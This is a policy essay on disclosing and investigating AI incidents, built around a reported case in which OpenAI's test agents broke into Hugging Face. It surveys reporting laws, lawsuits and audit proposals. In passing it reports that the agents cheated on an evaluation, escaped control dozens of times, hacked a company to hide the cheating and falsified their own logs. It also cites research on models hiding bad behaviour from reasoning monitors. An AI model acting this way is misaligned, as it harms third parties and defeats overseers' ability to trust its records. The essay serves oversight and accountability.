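A list of open questions also lets readers see when someone else has answered part of one. OpenAI has not published the agents' exact prompt, but Wijk and colleagues report that the agents were instructed to use only one specified weakness and warned that they would fail if they used another approach. This may help explain why agents that already had the right answer kept attacking.

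### When to publish a warning first

A joint record takes weeks, and other organisations may be exposed in the meantime. On July 24 Fortune reported that AI executives were demanding more details from OpenAI, which had promised to publish a technical report only after completing its review.

If outsiders can reduce the harm by acting now, and either company knows enough to tell them what to do, that company should publish a warning immediately, without the other's consent. Hugging Face met these conditions on July 16 when it advised users to replace their access tokens, but its notice also included a wrong guess about the attacker's model. An urgent warning should leave out any guess that doesn't change what readers need to do. People whose passwords or data the agents took should be told privately before the public warning.

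If a flaw in widely used software has no repair yet, the developer should normally tell the software's maker first and warn the public when the repair is released. If attackers are already using the flaw and customers can protect themselves by switching something off, the developer should warn the public without waiting for a repair, but leave out the method of attack.

The factual record also needs a deadline. Hugging Face published its timeline two weeks after it cut off the agents, while OpenAI's report came more than five weeks after it learned it was responsible. Thirty days for the shared facts would be demanding but possible, and the separate analyses could follow. If one company misses the deadline, the other should publish what it has and mark the missing answers, so that neither can block the record by replying slowly.

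### Editing, lawyers and dependence

A company without a formal veto can still weaken a report by asking for small changes in emphasis and wording until the criticism is gone. During drafting, the procedure should therefore allow requests only to correct a fact, with evidence, or to redact a specific secret. Every other objection goes on the list of disputes, in the objector's own words and under a strict word limit to keep the list short. An editor whom neither side employs should hold the draft and keep every version. This procedure won't detect a concession that one company extracts from the other in a private call.

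The greatest obstacle is probably that lawyers may refuse to take part. Expert witnesses in English courts can talk freely because a court rule protects their discussions. Two companies can promise not to use each other's statements in court, but that promise would not bind a customer or shareholder who sues either of them. Exchanging only logs and factual statements reduces the risk, since privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts. For example, CrowdStrike could keep the analysis it prepared for OpenAI's lawyers private, while OpenAI's own engineers confirmed times and server names.

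A cautious lawyer could still object that an agreed chronology saves a claimant a lot of work. The companies could then try a one-page record of only the main times, systems and types of data. If the developer refuses even that, the victim can publish its own half and list the questions it asked that the developer hasn't answered, with the date it asked them.

A victim's dependence on the developer is the hardest problem to fix. Hugging Face accepted special access to OpenAI's models before it published its timeline, and a smaller company might have far more to lose. The record should disclose any money, access or new business that the developer has given or promised the victim since the incident. The victim should also give the editor its list of disputes before negotiating over any of these. If it later drops an item, it should have to explain why, as an expert witness in an English court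 does after changing an opinion.

A victim without security staff would also need someone independent to read the developer's logs for it. Otherwise, an entry marked "agreed" might mean only that the victim couldn't check it.

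## Who could compel evidence after an AI incident

A shared record needs the developer's consent, so if the developer refuses, someone else must have the power to demand its transcripts, instructions and staff messages. A few laws now require AI developers to report serious incidents to a government, but legislators wrote them mainly with mass casualties in mind, and none entitles the victim to a copy of the report.

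### Reporting duties in California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53 requires companies that develop the largest models (those that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train) to report "critical safety incidents". The report can be very short, but it must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can also file reports, so a victim doesn't have to wait for the developer.

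Few incidents meet the law's criteria for reporting. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm also counts if it comes from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The break-in at Hugging Face appears to meet neither condition. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own logs, so OpenAI arguably had to report the deception. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it did, because the state's public records law does not apply to these reports.

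New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline but does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Under a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, a report should include the chain of events, the harm, the victim, and an analysis of the root cause that describes the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but a 2026 amendment postponed the rules for these systems until at least December 2027.

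| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers of the largest models | Large developers of such models | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
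| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Does the victim receive the report? | No | No | No |
| Does the public? | Only an anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | Only a yearly report by the office | No |
| Can officials demand transcripts or models? | Not under this law, though the attorney general has general subpoena powers | No express power to examine models | The European Commission can demand information and test the model |

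The EU's powers are the strongest of the three. The Commission can ask for access to a model or its source code, appoint outside experts, and fine a company that refuses. The fine can be up to 3% of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission received these powers on August 2, 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market. Most of the agents in the July incident were copies of an unreleased research prototype, but the rest were copies of a public model, which might be enough to bring the incident under the Act. A lab that tests only unreleased models would have a good argument that it doesn't have to report an incident to the EU.

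### What officials did after July

Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI does not appear to have faced criminal charges since, and the European Commission does not appear to have opened a formal inquiry. ABC News reported that OpenAI gave Canadian officials "an initial briefing" for their own review after agents tried to hack a government website in Canada.

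American legislators mostly asked questions. Ogles and Ramirez (2026), a Republican and a Democrat who lead the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to OpenAI on July 31 about the security of test environments. In September, senators from both parties sent separate requests for information (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). One of them, Josh Hawley, wrote to OpenAI that "the American people deserve to know the details" (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*). He gave the company until October 1 to answer 16 questions and said it had been reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*).

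Congress can compel a company to provide evidence by subpoena, but not by letter or invitation. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Hawley's subcommittee invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to a hearing on September 30, and he declined. The senators instead heard from METR's president, Chris Painter, who testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation and that hacking Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of the agents' larger effort to hide their cheating. Painter (2026) stressed in his written testimony, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. But METR had its facts because OpenAI gave METR's reviewers access, so even the Senate was relying on evidence that the developer had agreed to show.

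California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General, 2026). He sued on November 16. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing, and wants a court order to stop the harm, repayment of profits, and $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI". The first page of the complaint cites California's nuisance and unfair competition laws but not SB 53, the law written for AI incidents.

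The investigation produced at least one important fact. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state reports that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. This is the state's account, and OpenAI may have had legal grounds for withholding some documents. A company can resist a subpoena until a judge enforces it, and almost seven weeks after the September subpoena, the state apparently still did not have the detailed records it wanted.

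Prosecutors and attorneys general have a case to win, so they aren't neutral investigators, and someone needs to check their accounts against the evidence too. California's complaint asserts that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But OpenAI's August report says that its own alert on July 19 started the response and that it contacted Hugging Face the next day. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which announces a joint demand by 15 states, says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but OpenAI had not released it.

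No bill to create an AI incident board appears to have come before Congress. The closest proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members proposed in July. According to Politico (2026), it would require companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue to report incidents, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to slow or shut down a dangerous model. Shutting down a model could limit the damage, but it would not explain why the model misbehaved.

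### Why nobody has charged OpenAI

Schneier asked why OpenAI was not facing charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compared the attack with the Morris worm, another experiment that "escaped the lab". In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. A jury convicted him, and the appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove he intended to enter other people's computers without permission, but not that he intended the damage.

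That ruling makes the comparison less helpful, because Morris wrote his program to enter other people's machines, while nobody at OpenAI is known to have told the agents to enter Hugging Face's.

Leonard Bailey, who used to run the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit for computer crime, would not expect a charge under current law, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026). Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that a defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) also points out that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and suggests that Congress may need to change it.

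Others think the present law could reach a developer after repeated incidents. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents did this could plausibly claim not to have known they were capable of it. This is a strong argument that later developers are careless, but a developer can know that an agent might break into some company without knowing that it is breaking into a particular one. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the Senate that the published reports would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Ohm also wants strict liability, which requires no proof of intent, when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.

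The intent requirement affects what a developer is willing to write. A prosecutor would most want to know which employees knew that agents had escaped, and when. OpenAI's report is least informative on this point, since it doesn't explain why staff let the test continue on June 27. The omission may be innocent, but a lawyer would have good reason to recommend it either way.

A civil suit could avoid part of this problem. On September 29 a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI under California's hacking law. LASST argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It also relies on a California law, in force since January, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

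Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes that law as applying to AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff". The agents broke into Hugging Face, which is not suing, so OpenAI may argue that LASST can't use the law. If the suit survives, LASST could demand internal documents from OpenAI. A victim that sued would have the same right, but it may depend on the company it was suing.

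### What Cruise left out

The best test of a developer's report to regulators comes from a crash involving a driverless car. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it as it tried to pull over.

Cruise met officials the next day, planning to play them a video of the crash and let it "speak for itself". A poor internet connection interrupted the playback in some meetings, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging, though more than 100 employees already knew about it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to the federal road safety regulator. It told journalists the truth about the human driver, which favoured Cruise, but gave them a shorter video that ended before the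 car moved again.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the dragging from another agency and asked for the full video. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars.

Cruise then hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate its dealings with regulators, and published the findings in January 2024. The firm interviewed 88 people and blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. But it concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise had intended to mislead them. In November 2024, in a deal with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

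The law firm and the prosecutors may have weighed the same facts differently, and a company may admit something in a settlement to avoid a trial. Even so, an invited review that criticised almost everything about its client did not reach the conclusion that exposed the client to criminal liability. That is a reason for caution when an AI company publishes a review by its own lawyers.

The fines were small, totalling about $2.1 million. Cruise paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to the road safety regulator and $500,000 under the criminal settlement. Losing its permits harmed Cruise far more, because it could not carry passengers without them. Its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

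California had two advantages over Cruise that it lacks over an AI lab. It could check what Cruise's staff said against a video of the crash, whereas officials who receive a short description of an incident under SB 53 don't get a transcript with it. California could also take Cruise's cars off the road by suspending its permits, without waiting for a court, but a lab needs no state permit to train or test a model.

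### What an investigator would need

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what evidence could explain an incident and divide causes into three groups. System factors come from how a company built the agent, such as its training data, its standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as an unclear task or a tool with a security flaw. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly.

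The July incident had several causes, including training that rewarded rule-breaking, tasks that may have been impossible, and the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer.

To test such explanations, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, access to the system and documents about it, and information about the agent's tools. Ezell and colleagues distinguish what a company should include in its report from what it should keep and hand over if an investigator asks. This is a sensible way to handle sensitive material, since a first report can be brief if the company must preserve all the evidence behind it.

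Access to the system matters because documents may not show what caused an incident. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter people. OpenAI suspected that several training changes had combined to cause this, though each had looked beneficial by itself. An investigator with only the documents would have seen a list of apparent improvements. Someone has to run the model, and perhaps retrain it, to find out which changes caused the problem.

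These recommendations concern developers and the companies that deploy agents. An investigator would also need the victim's logs to measure the damage and to detect a falsified transcript. A victim that wants to hide its poor security might refuse to provide them, so the power to demand evidence should cover victims too.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular outside audits of the leading AI companies, with extra reviews after serious incidents. Auditors would interview staff and see training processes and internal records. The companies could correct factual errors in a draft report but not influence its conclusions. Auditors could publish a redacted version, and the full report would go to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator.

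The proposal ranks audits on four levels by how much auditors must trust the company. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they use more private information and examine the company as a whole. Only at the fourth could they rule out significant deception, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level. Even with subpoena power, a new board would therefore face the same technical limits as METR did.

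Most of these auditors would be private firms or nonprofits, which can't force a company to open its files. Governments could apply some pressure by refusing to buy from unaudited companies, as the proposal recommends. The advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies asked the Senate to make independent audits compulsory, arguing that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". An audit law would help before an incident, because auditors would already know the company and its records, but afterwards the victim would still need somebody with authority over both companies.

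### Objections to an investigator with legal powers

AI companies could object that an investigator would expose their trade secrets. In December 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data, and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). An investigator, however, could read the secrets privately and publish only what explains the incident. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises, or having an AI model summarise it for the other auditors. The objection is stronger if the victim is a competitor that wants its own engineers to help the investigation, as companies' engineers do in American air accident investigations. The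 investigator could then show those engineers only evidence about the attack on their company's systems.

Security is a harder problem, because an archive of transcripts would contain stolen passwords and working methods of attack that hackers would want. If the evidence stayed on the developer's machines instead, the developer could alter it. Copying only the relevant records and taking digital fingerprints of the rest at the start would reduce both risks.

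An investigator would also struggle to find staff. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that outside testers were short of time and under pressure from computing costs. California is "beefing up" its in-house expertise, in Bonta's words, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, but a state office will find it hard to match salaries at leading labs. A small board could borrow engineers from the companies involved, as the accident board does, and accept the resulting conflict of interest. It would also need a computing budget, because it would lose some of its independence if it relied on the developer for free use of its models, as METR's reviewers did.

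Borrowing staff could also lead an investigator to serve the industry it examines, a problem known as capture. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and would stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors. Several of these authors, including Painter of METR, work for evaluation groups that might gain business from the proposal, but the safeguards would restrict those groups too.

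Critics also worry about capture by a movement. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, many of whose followers consider AI an extreme danger. A board whose members come from several backgrounds and publish their disagreements would address this worry better than a search for experts with no opinions. Politicians also threaten such a board, as the dismissal of the Cyber Safety Review Board showed. Congress could give an AI board a legal basis and its members fixed terms, though a hostile administration could still cut its budget or leave seats empty.

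The most serious objection is that companies will say less if they fear the investigator. Lawyers already discourage written reports after data breaches, and a lab might keep fewer logs or avoid asking its staff what happened. The law could reduce this fear by barring courts from using an investigation board's conclusions in suits for damages, as with air accidents. It would also have to make companies keep transcripts for a fixed period and punish them for deleting any, so that a lab couldn't protect itself by having nothing to hand over.

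Even a strict rule on keeping logs would not ensure that the logs reveal bad behaviour. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which models learned to hide bad behaviour after training penalised them for writing about it in their reasoning. A lab that feared investigators could train its models to write more innocent transcripts, then hand over all of them. A lab could also do this by accident while trying to make its models behave better. An investigator would therefore also need the training records to judge how far to trust the transcripts.
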